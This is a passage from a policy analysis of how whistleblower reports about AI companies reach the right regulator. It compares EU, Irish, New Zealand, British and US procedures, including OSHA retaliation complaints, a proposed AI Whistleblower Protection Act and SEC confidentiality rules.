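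The AI Office's public complaint tool combines the two methods. The European Commission tells people when their complaint is outside the office's remit, and may refer it to a national authority if the complainant agreed beforehand. Complainants can therefore block a referral, which the directive does not allow whistleblowers to do. But their agreement does not guarantee a referral, because the Commission is not obliged to make one.

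New Zealand also lets the agency decide whether to pass a report on. Its 2022 whistleblower law lets workers go directly to an "appropriate authority", which may decline the disclosure or refer it elsewhere, according to the Public Service Commission's *Protected Disclosures Act 2022 Guidance*. MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *The Protected Disclosures (Protection of Whistleblowers) Act 2022*, a law firm's summary, lists the steps a recipient should take. These include giving reasons for its decision and asking whether the worker has made the same disclosure to anyone else, a step with no equivalent in the EU directive. An official who learns early that another regulator has the same report can call that regulator, which makes it less likely that each will wait for the other to act.

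New Zealand also protects workers who technically fail to comply with its whistleblowing law but have substantially complied, according to Business Central's *Protected Disclosures Act 2000* (2022), a guide from an employers' organisation. A worker who reports to the wrong agency may therefore be safer in New Zealand than in an EU country that does not protect reports to the police, although the agency has no general duty to pass the report to a more suitable one.

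An agency could combine the two methods by telling the worker immediately which body seems right and offering to forward the report within a few days unless the worker objects. A worker in a hurry could then write to that body the same day.

### The private chats

In part (c) of the invented case, the company's test data contains private chats of British and EU users. Suppose the company has its European headquarters in Dublin. The engineer in California sees this as a broken promise to customers and reports it to the CCPC, Ireland's consumer regulator, two weeks before the release.

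As a prescribed person, the CCPC should acknowledge the report within seven days. It enforces consumer law, so it might keep the question of whether the company misled its users. The misuse of personal data is a matter for Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The CCPC can send that part there directly, which the directive requires only within a reasonable time, or send it to the Commissioner, who then has 14 days to choose a recipient. The Data Protection Commission would have seven days to object, but is unlikely to dispute that privacy is its responsibility. The engineer should be told about the transfer, and the three months for feedback would probably run from the date the Data Protection Commission received the report.

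If the CCPC takes a week and the Commissioner uses his full 14 days, the privacy regulator gets the report a week after the model goes on sale. This delay may not matter much for part (c), because the company has already misused the chats and the regulator can investigate after the release as long as nobody has deleted the test data. The same delay would make a report about the weapons results far less useful.

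The chats come from users in several EU countries, and the directive does not say whether an authority must send a report to another country. EU data protection law partly fills this gap. In cross-border cases, the lead authority is the regulator in the country where the company has its main EU establishment, so officials in Dublin would coordinate with their counterparts elsewhere.

The engineer would have to report the British users' chats separately. Britain's Information Commissioner is not a competent authority under the directive, so Article 11(6) does not oblige anyone in Dublin to forward the report to it.

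The engineer's contract is Californian, so EU law would not protect them from retaliation. The Irish Commissioner could still pass the report on, because it does so without deciding whether the person who made the report qualifies for protection. A colleague employed in the Dublin office could use the same procedure and bring a claim before the Workplace Relations Commission if the company retaliated.

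## Why retaliation complaints go to the Department of Labor

A duty to pass reports on helps information about a danger reach the right agency, but it does nothing for a worker whose employer has fired them in the meantime. In the United States, that worker usually has to open a second case. The safety report goes to the agency that regulates the subject, while the retaliation complaint goes to the Department of Labor. The department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), best known for inspecting factories and building sites, investigates the complaint.

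OSHA receives both the original report and the retaliation complaint when the report is about safety at work, as with the suspended roofer in OSHA's *Whistleblower Investigations Manual* (2022). In most other industries, the two go to different agencies. An airline mechanic reports a faulty repair to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and an engineer at a nuclear plant reports a leak to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If their employers punish them for reporting, they file their retaliation complaints with OSHA.

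This arrangement grew one law at a time. Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 bans retaliation against people who raise workplace safety concerns. Congress later put similar bans into laws on transport, pollution, food, finance and other subjects, and made the Secretary of Labor responsible for them. The Department of Labor says in its 2027 budget request that it gave each new responsibility to OSHA, which now enforces 25 of these laws.

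None of the 25 laws is about AI, so an AI engineer can use one only if the report also concerns a subject it covers. In the invented case, the false statement to investors could fall under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if the company's shares are publicly traded. Section 11(c) is about dangers to people at work and would not normally cover a model that endangers the public. None of the other laws clearly covers the missing weapons results or the private chats. Some whistleblower laws do not involve the Department of Labor. A worker who relies on California's SB 53 or the Dodd-Frank Act can sue without going to OSHA first.

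### For and against the separation

The main argument for using one agency is that retaliation cases are much alike. Under each of the 25 laws, the investigator asks whether the worker did something the law protects, whether the employer knew or suspected it, whether the employer then punished the worker, and whether it did so at least partly because of the report. Only the first depends much on the industry. OSHA's *What to Expect During a Whistleblower Investigation* says the investigation is generally the same whichever law applies. Someone who has investigated many dismissals should be good at recognising a performance problem that the employer made up afterwards, whether the worker repaired aircraft or tested AI models.

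As a separate agency, OSHA may also find it easier to be neutral, because it has no case of its own to make about the weapons results. A safety regulator wants the worker's evidence and often needs the company's cooperation. If California's Attorney General also decided whether the engineer should get the job back, the company could complain that the office was rewarding its own witness. The engineer might worry that officials would drop the retaliation claim to stay on good terms with the company.

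Critics can reply that it is sometimes very hard to judge whether an engineer's belief was reasonable. Suppose the company says that its model revealed nothing a student could not find in a library, and that no competent engineer would have thought otherwise. An investigator would need some understanding of both biology and AI to assess the engineer's belief, even without having to decide whether the model was dangerous. The Department says that cases under laws other than section 11(c) may take longer because of their specialised requirements, and it wants to hire investigators who understand them.

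The worker also has to file twice. The two filings have different deadlines, and the company's lawyers can search them for contradictions. A worker who files only one may wrongly assume that it covers both. Filing the retaliation complaint can also reveal the worker's identity. An engineer can report the weapons results through an anonymous channel, but when OSHA opens a retaliation case, it notifies the employer and normally sends a copy of the complaint. An anonymous reporter may have a weaker claim anyway, because the employer can say it did not know who made the report. Having the safety regulator hear the claim would remove the duplicate paperwork but would not solve the problems with anonymity.

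### Filing in time

A worker can complain to OSHA by telephone, in writing or online, in any language. The worker does not have to name the law that the employer broke, because OSHA's staff must work out which laws apply. The deadline is strict, however, and depends on the subject of the original report.

| Deadline to complain | Laws | Examples of agencies that regulate the subject |
|---|---|---|
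| 30 days | Section 11(c) and six environmental laws | OSHA, Environmental Protection Agency |
| 60 days | Shipping container safety | Coast Guard |
| 90 days | Aviation safety, money laundering, asbestos in schools | FAA, Treasury, Environmental Protection Agency |
| 180 days | 14 laws, including those on securities, nuclear safety, railways and food | SEC, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Federal Railroad Administration, Food and Drug Administration |

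The filing period normally begins when the employer tells the worker its decision. Suppose a chemical company fires a chemist on 1 March for reporting both water pollution and a false statement to shareholders. The chemist has until 31 March to complain under the water pollution law, but until 28 August to complain under Sarbanes-Oxley.

OSHA excuses some workers who miss the deadline because they filed with the wrong agency, but it does not accept being unaware of the deadline as an excuse. If a pilot sends a retaliation complaint to the FAA within 90 days, OSHA treats it as filed on time, even if OSHA receives it later, because the FAA cannot award the pilot a remedy. If the first agency could have awarded one, the complaint is late unless the worker has another excuse. This works like a limited no-wrong-door rule, but it covers only retaliation complaints, so a pilot who told the FAA about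 a defective engine without mentioning being fired has not filed a complaint that counts.

### From screening to findings

An investigator first interviews the worker and checks that the complaint is on time, that the law covers both worker and employer, and that the worker has alleged all the elements of retaliation. If something is missing, the worker usually gets about ten days to supply it. If the complaint fails this screening, OSHA offers to close it without telling the employer. A worker who refuses gets a formal dismissal they can contest, but OSHA then sends the employer a copy of the complaint.

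Most complaints do not get past this stage. OSHA received 14,125 complaints in the fiscal year ending September 2025 and opened formal cases for 3,352, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. The difference does not show how many workers chose the wrong agency, because some complaints were presumably late or incomplete, and OSHA refers others to state agencies that enforce workplace safety law.

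Once a case is open, the investigator asks the employer for a written response, interviews witnesses and collects documents. The rest of the procedure depends on the law. The procedure that matters most for AI comes from a 2000 aviation statute known as AIR21, which Congress has borrowed for later laws, including one on money laundering. OSHA's *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Anti-Money Laundering Act* (2025) sets it out in these steps:

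1. The Department of Labor has 60 days to investigate.
2. If OSHA finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, it issues a preliminary order, which can include reinstatement and back pay. Otherwise it dismisses the complaint.
3. Either side has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who considers the case afresh.
4. The losing side can ask the Department's Administrative Review Board to review the judge's decision.
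5. Either side can take the Department's final order to a federal court of appeals within 60 days.

An employer that objects to the preliminary order can delay paying the money, but must still reinstate the worker while the case continues. Reinstatement is valuable to someone without an income. An AI company would probably strongly resist reinstating an engineer it had accused of leaking secrets, since the engineer would need access to its systems again.

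Investigations often appear to run well past the 60-day limit. At the end of the 2025 fiscal year, the average open investigation was 151 days old. That average covers all 25 laws and includes only unfinished cases, so it does not show how long a typical worker waits for a result.

Workers who complain under section 11(c) have fewer options. They get no hearing before an administrative law judge. If OSHA finds in a worker's favour, the Department's lawyers decide whether to sue the employer. If OSHA dismisses the complaint, the worker can only ask OSHA to review its decision. About 70% of the complaints OSHA receives concern section 11(c), so most complaints cannot go through several levels of appeal.

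### Leaving for federal court

Fifteen of the 25 laws have a "kick-out" provision, which lets the worker move the case to a federal district court if the Department takes too long. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the worker can do this if the Department has not issued a final decision within 180 days. Finishing the investigation by then does not necessarily keep the case out of court. If either side asks for a hearing, the case will very likely last longer than 180 days.

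A worker who moves a case from the Department to court may have to pay a lawyer and will face a longer and more formal procedure. An employer with plenty of money may also prefer to fight in court. But the worker gets a judge from outside the Department and, under many of these laws, a jury. The aviation statute has no kick-out provision allowing this move, so a pilot must wait for the Department to decide.

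### The route in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The bill before the U.S. Congress would have AI workers file retaliation complaints with the Secretary of Labor under the aviation procedure. After 180 days, a worker could take the case to federal court, unless the employer showed that the worker had caused the delay in bad faith. Either side could request a jury trial there. A worker who won would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. A company could not use an employment contract to waive these rights or to send the dispute to private arbitration.

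Under the bill, a worker could lose the right to sue long before the deadline for lawsuits, because the worker must first complain to the Department. The bill sets no deadline for that complaint, so the aviation statute's 90 days would probably apply, which is how OSHA reads similar wording in the money laundering law. The bill's limits for lawsuits are much longer, including one of six years from the retaliation. An engineer who consulted a lawyer four months after being fired would probably have lost the right to sue, even with years left before the lawsuit deadline. Congress could reduce this risk by writing Sarbanes-Oxley's 180 days into the bill.

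Suppose the bill is law and the company fires the engineer on 1 March for sending the weapons results to a federal agency. The engineer has until 30 May to file a complaint. If the engineer files on 1 April, the Department should finish investigating by 31 May, and if it has issued no final decision by 28 September, the engineer can go to court. The model may be on sale throughout this time. OSHA could order the company to take the engineer back, but could not order it to change the model.

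### Passing the danger to a partner agency

OSHA investigators often learn about the danger while investigating the dismissal. The OSHA manual tells them to pass this information to "partner agencies", which regulate the subjects the whistleblower laws cover. Aviation is one example.

Suppose an airline fires a mechanic for reporting faulty repairs. OSHA must send the FAA a copy of the complaint no later than the day it notifies the airline. Before notifying the airline, the investigator should find out whether an FAA inspection may be pending. If so, the FAA can ask OSHA to delay the letter so that the airline does not learn inspectors are coming. If a witness later describes a second hazard, the investigator should promptly refer that too. OSHA also sends the FAA its findings. Even if OSHA closes the complaint at screening, it should send the FAA a copy, though it can remove the mechanic's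 name on request.

This makes the FAA more likely to learn about the repairs, but it is a poor substitute for a safety report, because the mechanic wrote the complaint to get a job back and may have described the repairs in a single sentence. OSHA therefore also tells complainants that they may wish to report the danger to the partner agency themselves. The manual is an internal instruction and creates no legal rights, so a mechanic whose complaint never reached the FAA could not use it to sue OSHA.

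Memoranda of understanding add detail to some of these relationships. One from 2017 covers the National Labor Relations Board, which protects workers who act together to improve their conditions. If someone complains to OSHA under section 11(c) after raising a safety problem with or for colleagues, OSHA tells them they can also file a charge with the Board. If the complaint is on time, OSHA gives the Board the names and contact details of the worker and the employer. If the worker has missed OSHA's 30-day deadline, OSHA must reject the complaint, but it recommends contacting the Board quickly because the Board allows six months.

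OSHA also directs people who come to it by mistake to other agencies. Its online form now does this while they are filling it in. Under a nationwide pilot for sorting complaints, OSHA also gives people whose complaints it closes the details of any other bodies that may be able to help.

There may be no established channel for referring dangers from AI. The manual's list of partners includes no agency responsible for AI models, and it omits both the Federal Trade Commission and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The list is not exhaustive, so OSHA could send information to either. But under the manual, investigators are to refer dangers "through established channels", so a channel would have to be set up first. If the engineer filed a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint about being fired for reporting the false statement to investors, a copy of the complaint would go to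 the SEC.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would leave this gap open. The aviation statute requires the Secretary of Labor to notify the head of the FAA of each complaint. The bill borrows that procedure but requires notice to the employer and anyone else named in the complaint, not to an AI agency. OSHA could partly close the gap by regulation. Under its money laundering rule, it sends complaints and findings to the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, and the Treasury may take part in hearings. For AI, OSHA would have to decide which agency should receive copies, unless Congress named one in the bill.

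### Attaullah Baig and WhatsApp

Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, used both procedures. He says he discovered serious security failures in 2021, soon after joining the Meta-owned company. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*, he alleged that 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that intruders took over the accounts of 100,000 users a day. He believed Meta was violating securities law and a Federal Trade Commission order under which it had paid $5 billion and promised stronger privacy protection.

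Baig wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in January 2024. That November he went to the SEC and told Zuckerberg he had. He filed a retaliation complaint with OSHA in January 2025, and Meta dismissed him the next month. In September 2025 he used the kick-out provision to move to federal court. *Complaint for Violations of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (Baig, 2025) names Meta, Zuckerberg and four other people as defendants.

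Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the case on 23 March 2026, but left Baig free to try again. She found that he had not alleged enough facts to show that he had reported a breach of the SEC's rules on disclosing cybersecurity problems, or the elements of securities or wire fraud (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit*, 2026). His security reports also did not relate to internal accounting controls (Kim, *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now*, 2026). The ruling did not settle whether WhatsApp was insecure or why Meta had fired him.

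Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed* (2026) describes Baig's suit as being about possible violations of the Federal Trade Commission's order. None of the 25 laws deals specifically with reports of such violations, so he had to present a complaint about security and privacy as one about fraud on investors. Filing with the SEC did not remove that need, because protection under Sarbanes-Oxley depends on what the worker reported as well as who received the report.

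An AI engineer in the same position would do better under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that would cover any breach of federal law connected with AI. The engineer would still have to show that the people responsible for the retaliation knew about the report. Meta has since asked the court to dismiss the fourth version of Baig's complaint permanently, arguing that it still fails to show that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about his protected reports (Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*). Telling the chief executive may not be enough if someone lower down made the decision. Workers who want legal protection therefore have a reason to tell their own managers when they report to a regulator, even though this also makes them easier to punish.

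### Fewer investigators for more cases

Any new AI law would give more work to a programme that has lost staff. OSHA opened 3,352 cases in 2025, up from an average of 3,027 a year from 2018 to 2023, according to *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, an analysis by the law firm Conn Maciel Carey. Over roughly the same period, the programme's staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114.

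It is unclear when most of the fall happened, because OSHA's budget document gives the 2025 figure as 114 in one table and as 141, described as actual staff, in another. OSHA completed 3,245 investigations that year, and special teams helped to reduce the average age of open cases from 187 days to 151. If it did this with 114 people, it coped well with the cuts, but if it had 141, most of the loss came afterwards and the results are weak evidence of how the smaller staff will manage.

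OSHA expected to complete only 2,574 cases in the 2026 fiscal year, about a fifth fewer. If it opened as many cases as in 2025, it would open nearly 800 more than it completed. An AI law might not add many complaints to the roughly 14,000 already filed each year, because relatively few people build advanced models. But the cases could be slow, since investigators would be dealing with an unfamiliar industry and a statute no court had interpreted.

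### The proposed Office of Civil Rights

In its budget for the 2027 fiscal year, the Trump administration proposed moving most of OSHA's whistleblower work to an expanded Office of Civil Rights within the Department of Labor. OSHA would keep section 11(c) and 76 staff. The Office of Civil Rights would take over the other 24 laws, along with 38 staff.

The Department of Labor argues that these laws have slowed OSHA's work on workplace safety complaints, and that a separate office could more easily develop specialist investigators. The Department thereby accepts one of the main criticisms of the present system. But the new office would have 110 staff, who would also handle discrimination complaints within the Department and check whether federal contractors treat veterans and disabled people fairly. The Department plans to train employees to work across these programmes, which may leave them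 less time to become experts in securities fraud, let alone AI.

The 24 laws would get a third of the investigators, which is roughly in line with their share of complaints (about 30%), but this may be too few because the Department says these cases may take longer. Conn Maciel Carey also points out that nobody has explained who would investigate a complaint that falls under both section 11(c) and another law. A worker could then have to deal with two offices of the same department over a single dismissal.

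Congress had rejected similar cuts to the Department's budget the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Doubles Down on Labor Department Budget Cuts for 2027* (2026). On 9 June 2026, the House Appropriations Committee approved $576.9 million for OSHA, slightly less than the administration had requested. The Senate committee had not yet published a bill (Safety+Health's *House Appropriations Committee approves bill that would cut safety agency budgets*). The total alone does not show whether the House committee accepted the transfer.

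The Secretary of Labor may be able to reassign the work anyway. Employment lawyers told Bloomberg Law that the whistleblower laws outside the Occupational Safety and Health Act allow the secretary to assign it to other offices (*Trump’s DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns*). The AI Whistleblower Protection Act names only the Secretary of Labor, so if Congress passed it after such a move, AI workers' complaints would probably go to the new office without any change to the bill. Workers who followed older advice and wrote to OSHA would still reach the right department, but officials would have to forward their complaints to the new office.

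## How often reports reach the wrong agency

How much effort a government should put into redirecting safety reports depends partly on how often workers send them to the wrong agency. OSHA, for example, directs people elsewhere when they bring it a complaint it cannot handle. If misdirected reports are rare, a list of approved recipients may be enough. If they are common, the government needs to require agencies to forward them or have a single office receive and sort all reports.

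Britain has good evidence on how often reports reach the wrong agency, because most bodies on its list must report every year on the disclosures they receive, and two large studies have examined the system. Estimates range from about 2% of reports to 90%, depending on the agency and what it counts.

### Two British studies

The National Audit Office's 2015 study provides only indirect evidence on misdirected reports, because the auditors did not publish a count of them. They examined their own office's work and five bodies on the list: the regulators for health and social care, financial conduct, workplace safety and railways, and the Independent Police Complaints Commission. They surveyed 190 staff at the five bodies, read case files, checked websites and spoke to 28 whistleblowers.

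Only 42% of the staff had heard the term "prescribed person", and 17% of those described it incorrectly. Among the 107 staff most likely to hear from a whistleblower, 49% knew the term. An official can pass a report to the right colleague without knowing the term, and 86% said they knew their organisation's responsibilities towards whistleblowers. Not knowing it matters more when an official sends a worker to another agency, because someone who does not know that the law favours listed bodies cannot warn the worker that the next agency may not be listed.

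The interviews also revealed a problem that a count of misdirected reports would miss. Several police officers had correctly taken concerns about their own forces to the complaints commission, which was the listed body, but it could not investigate a concern that came to it directly. It had to forward the information to the police force, then wait to see whether the force would record the matter and send it back.

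The rail regulator added a link on its website to a separate site for consumers with complaints. The auditors found that this reduced the number of inappropriate concerns the regulator received, but they did not give figures.

For the later study, Grant Thornton held six focus groups and 35 interviews: 14 with whistleblowers, eight with employers and 13 with people from listed bodies. Most of the whistleblowers knew which listed body to approach and found it easy to report there. They had learned where to report from their careers, their own research or an organisation that advises whistleblowers.

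Officials described something quite different. Some said they regularly received disclosures outside their scope, and one put the share as high as 90%.

Both accounts could be accurate. The whistleblowers in the study had persisted, and workers who wrote to the wrong body and then gave up would have been hard to recruit. However, the study's evidence leaned towards bad experiences, which makes its finding that most whistleblowers had no trouble on this point more convincing. The 90% figure is one person's estimate for one unnamed body, so it may be right for that body but cannot be applied to the whole list.

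According to the publications that Grant Thornton reviewed, some workers choose the wrong body because they do not know which one is right, and others because they do not trust the right one. Better guidance helps only the workers who do not know. Forwarding can harm workers who distrust the right body, because the first agency may send the report to the regulator they were trying to avoid. This is another reason to let workers object before a transfer.

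### After a wrong choice

Officials told Grant Thornton that they sometimes refer a misdirected report to the right organisation, where data-sharing rules allow it. More often, they tell the worker which organisation to contact.

An agency can signpost a worker to the right agency only if it can contact them. In 2025/26, 32% of the people who reported to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) left no contact details. If one of them has chosen the wrong agency, officials must forward the report or drop it, unless the worker used a channel that allows anonymous replies.

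When forwarding reports, some officials did not know whom to contact at other listed bodies, and some had trouble getting local authorities to respond. Employment tribunals can also pass a retaliation claim to a regulator if the worker asks for this on the claim form, but one official said the forms that arrived were often unrelated to the regulator's remit.

Two financial regulators routinely exchange whistleblowers' reports. A wide range of the publications state that no mechanisms exist to ensure effective coordination when a complex report concerns several bodies, which is too sweeping, at least for finance.

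### From 2% to 90%

The lowest estimates come from the regulators' own annual reports. The FCA received 1,375 whistleblowing reports in the year to March 2026 and closed 1,252 cases, according to its *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026). It put 24 of the closed cases in a category called "Other", which combines duplicates, reports with very little detail and reports about matters outside its remit. Even if all 24 had gone to the wrong agency, they would make up only 2% of closed cases.

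The National Audit Office's experience is much closer to the official's 90%. Its *Whistleblowing Annual Report* (2025) covers 115 disclosures from the year to March 2025. The office acted on 48 and referred 66 elsewhere, 30 to bodies such as the National Crime Agency and the NHS Counter Fraud Authority and 36 to the auditors of local councils. People often ask it to investigate councils, which it has no power to do. The mistake is understandable because the office's entry on the list includes "fraud and corruption in relation to the provision of public services", and councils provide many public services.

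The office classes only 17% of the disclosures, or about 20, as concerning local government, which is hard to reconcile with its figure of 36 referrals to council auditors. It says that in council cases it gives whistleblowers the auditor's contact details where appropriate, so some of the 36 may be cases where it only passed on those details.

Three other annual reports give partial figures. The Bank of England's *Prescribed Persons (Reports on Disclosures of Information) Regulations 2017* (2026) covers the Bank and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. The Charity Commission (2025) records an outcome for each case it closes, and one possible outcome is signposting to another regulator. In *Whistleblowing disclosures*, the ICO, which regulates data protection, counts the reports it passed to outside bodies for intelligence purposes.

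| Recipient | What the figure measures | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA, 2025/26 | Closed cases that were duplicates, thin or outside its remit | 24 of 1,252 | 2% |
| ICO, 2023/24 | Disclosures referred to outside bodies | 5 of 252 | 2% |
| Charity Commission, 2024/25 | Closed cases signposted to another regulator | 7 of 312 | 2% |
| Bank of England, 2025/26 | Disclosures about firms or issues outside its remit | 7 of 271 | 3% |
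| National Audit Office, 2024/25 | Disclosures referred to another body or a local auditor | 66 of 115 | 57% |
| Unnamed body in Grant Thornton, 2023 | One interviewee's estimate of disclosures outside its scope | Not given | Up to 90% |

#### How both extremes can be true

Part of the gap probably reflects real differences between agencies. The FCA regulates a single large industry and sets rules on how firms in it treat whistleblowers, so a bank employee is likely to have heard of it. An obscure agency, or one whose name suggests wider powers than it has, will receive more misdirected reports.

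A low average can also hide a high rate at one body. Suppose the unnamed body receives 50 disclosures a year and 45 of them belong elsewhere. Adding these to the FCA's closed cases gives at most 69 misdirected reports out of 1,302, or about 5%, even though nine out of ten workers who approached the smaller body should have reported elsewhere.

The agencies also count reports differently. The FCA's annual report covers cases that its staff reviewed under the whistleblowing process. Money Age's *FCA receives 281 whistleblowing reports in Q4 2025* quotes the FCA as saying it assesses every report it receives "that falls within our remit". If staff turn away a misdirected phone call before opening a case, the call is not counted, and the true share of misdirected reports is higher than 2%.

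Misrouted allegations can also go uncounted when a report covers several subjects. The FCA's 1,375 reports contained 4,375 allegations, an average of about three each. A report can presumably stay out of the "Other" category if just one of its allegations belongs to the FCA. If the London engineer in the invented case sent the FCA all three parts, the false statement to investors could be enough to make the report look correctly addressed, even though the FCA has no power over the weapons results or the private chats.

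#### The right agency, but not the only one

The Bank of England's figures show that regulators may need to share many reports even when workers choose well. The Bank judged 257 of its 271 disclosures to be legally protected and within its remit. Workers sent only 35 of these to both regulators themselves. The FCA passed on another 176, and the Prudential Regulation Authority passed 30 to the FCA, so both regulators saw 241 of the 257, or 94%.

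Few of the 176 reports were likely sent to the FCA by mistake. Large British banks and insurers answer to the FCA for their conduct and to the Bank of England for their financial soundness, so the FCA was often a correct recipient, though not the only one. If the two regulators had not shared reports, the Bank would have missed most of these even if every worker had followed the list.

The sharing may also lower the Bank's 3%, because most of its protected disclosures had already gone through another regulator and only 81 came directly from workers. If all seven misdirected disclosures also came directly, they made up 7% or 8% of what workers sent to the Bank.

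These two regulators are a favourable case because they oversee many of the same firms and the law requires them to coordinate. The Bank's figures are good evidence that regulators can share reports routinely, but not that an AI testing body and a securities regulator would do so without a similar duty to coordinate.

### Why official figures cannot settle the question

The annual reports can leave out the most relevant number, which is how many disclosures went to the wrong body. Under *The Prescribed Persons (Reports on Disclosures of Information) Regulations 2017* (2017), a listed body is "not required" to report on disclosures that it reasonably believes fall outside its remit, though some bodies, including the Bank, mention them anyway.

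The totals also depend on definitions. Pensions Age's *TPR reveals 99.9% fall in whistleblowing disclosures following policy change* reports that the Pensions Regulator's count dropped from 7,476 in 2021/22 to seven in 2022/23. The regulator explained that it had adopted a new policy that defined "whistleblower" precisely, and that it still received a large volume of reports. When later asked for the number of concerns of any kind, the Pensions Regulator (2026) reported 8,345 for 2022/23 and 9,836 two years later. These totals include concerns from people who are not workers, so they do not show how many whistleblowers the new definition excluded, but they do show that the count of seven is almost no guide to how many people were contacting the regulator.

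Official figures on results are also hard to interpret, because a referral counts as "further action" whatever the second agency does with it. In the National Crime Agency's *Prescribed person reporting 2025-26* (2026), five of six qualifying disclosures led to further action, which in each case meant referring or sharing the information with another body. The agency does not say what those bodies did next. It treats all six disclosures as within its own remit, and another organisation was better placed to look at the five, so they are not evidence that workers chose the wrong agency.

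The Serious Fraud Office's *Information for whistleblowers* defines "action" even more loosely. It reports action on 153 of 167 disclosures in 2024/25, or 92%, but this includes sending a personalised response, so a letter suggesting that the worker try someone else would count. In the other 14 cases, the office had no contact details and took no further action.

Even perfect annual reports would miss many mistakes. Organisations outside the list have no duty to publish one, so a worker who wrongly goes to the police will not appear in these statistics. MPs and ministers are on the list but are exempt from publishing. Workers who give up do not appear either. The legal scholars Savage and Hyde, quoted by the National Audit Office, warned that workers who cannot find clear information may "either say nothing" or go to a body without the power to help. A confusing list could therefore lead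 to few misdirected reports because it discourages workers from reporting.

Ministers could improve the figures by amending the 2017 regulations to require each body to publish how many reports fell outside its remit, where it sent them, whether it forwarded them or only told the worker where to go, and whether the next agency accepted them. Ireland's Commissioner already publishes much of this about the reports he transmits. The extra work should be modest, because each body already has to identify the reports outside its remit to exclude them from its figures.

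### What this means for AI

None of the percentages can be applied to AI reports. The British recipients mostly oversee established industries or public spending, and their figures do not separate reports from AI companies. The ICO's figures are the closest in subject, since they could include reports that an AI developer misused personal data. But the ICO took further action on only 44 of its 252 disclosures, and it does not say how many of the others belonged to another agency.

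Better figures may come from the new AI channels. The summaries due from California's Attorney General from 2027 will cover reports that reached the Attorney General, so they may show little about engineers who went elsewhere by mistake. New York's portal takes complaints on every subject, so its total would help only if the office running it counted AI complaints separately. The EU's AI Office is best placed to measure misdirection because its staff tell each whistleblower whether the office is competent to handle the case. It would only need to publish how often the answer is no and what staff then did with those reports.

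Early figures will be hard to interpret because few people work on advanced models and fewer still will report their employer. If ten engineers contact a new office in its first year and two should have gone elsewhere, the observed rate is 20%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. At the low end of that range, a list would work well, while at the high end it would not work for about half of the people using it.

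British whistleblowers who found the right body easily had relied on experience, research or advice. An AI engineer is less likely than a banker to have dealt with a regulator, and Britain's list names no recipient for the technology industry. This suggests that British AI workers would send reports to the wrong body more often than the FCA's whistleblowers do. However, they work for few companies, so they are easier to reach with clear guidance, and groups such as AIWI already publish directories of recipients for them.

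California's SB 53 allows reports to any federal authority, so a low rate of legal mistakes would not mean that reports were reaching people able to act on them.

The acceptable rate also depends on how much harm a misrouted report does. If 2% of reports about late pension contributions reach the wrong agency, the regulator will probably hear about the same employers from someone else. But only a handful of people may know that an AI company has left out its weapons test results, and if one of them writes to the wrong agency two weeks before the release, there may be no other report.

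Uncertainty about how often reports reach the wrong agency is a stronger argument against creating a new office than against requiring agencies to forward misdirected reports. A government has to pay for an office and its staff before it knows how many reports they will need to redirect. A forwarding requirement creates work only when an agency receives a misdirected report.

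## Sharing a report between agencies without exposing its source

An agency that receives a misdirected report can forward it and have no further role. But when a report is the responsibility of several agencies, each needs it, and they often need the same evidence. Such reports may be common. In British finance, both main regulators saw 94% of the disclosures that the Bank of England judged to be protected and within its remit.

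Sharing a report keeps agencies from working with only part of the information, but every new recipient adds people who could reveal the source, deliberately or by accident. The extra risk is hard to measure, because a worker whose employer finds out may never learn which copy revealed their identity. As an invented example, if each agency had a 2% chance of exposing the source, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one of five agencies would do so is almost 10%. Agencies differ a great deal in how well they keep secrets, so it matters which agencies receive the report as well as how many.

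### The SEC's power to share

Section 21F(h)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act bars the SEC from disclosing information that "could reasonably be expected to reveal the identity of a whistleblower". This covers more than a name, since a test result that only a few people at a company have seen may identify the person who reported it.

The SEC may still give this information to eight kinds of recipient, but only if it first decides that sharing is necessary both to carry out the purposes of the Act and "to protect investors".

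| Recipient | What it must keep secret |
|---|---|
| US Attorney General | Anything that could reveal the source, under the rules that bind the SEC |
| "An appropriate regulatory authority" | The same |
| Self-regulatory organisations, such as stock exchanges | The same |
| State attorneys general, in connection with a criminal investigation | The same |
| "Any appropriate State regulatory authority" | The same |
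| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors | The same |
| Foreign securities authorities | Whatever the SEC considers appropriate |
| Foreign law enforcement authorities | Whatever the SEC considers appropriate |

The secrecy has limits. The SEC may have to identify the whistleblower to a defendant once it brings a public case. Federal prosecutors can also present the evidence to a grand jury or share it with potential witnesses and defendants during a criminal investigation.

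The SEC doesn't have to share a report, decide by a deadline whether to share it, or tell the whistleblower what it decides. The SEC's *Filing Guidance and Confidentiality* (2017) warns that the extra secrecy Congress gave whistleblowers may "limit or delay" the agency's ability to give their identity to other agencies.

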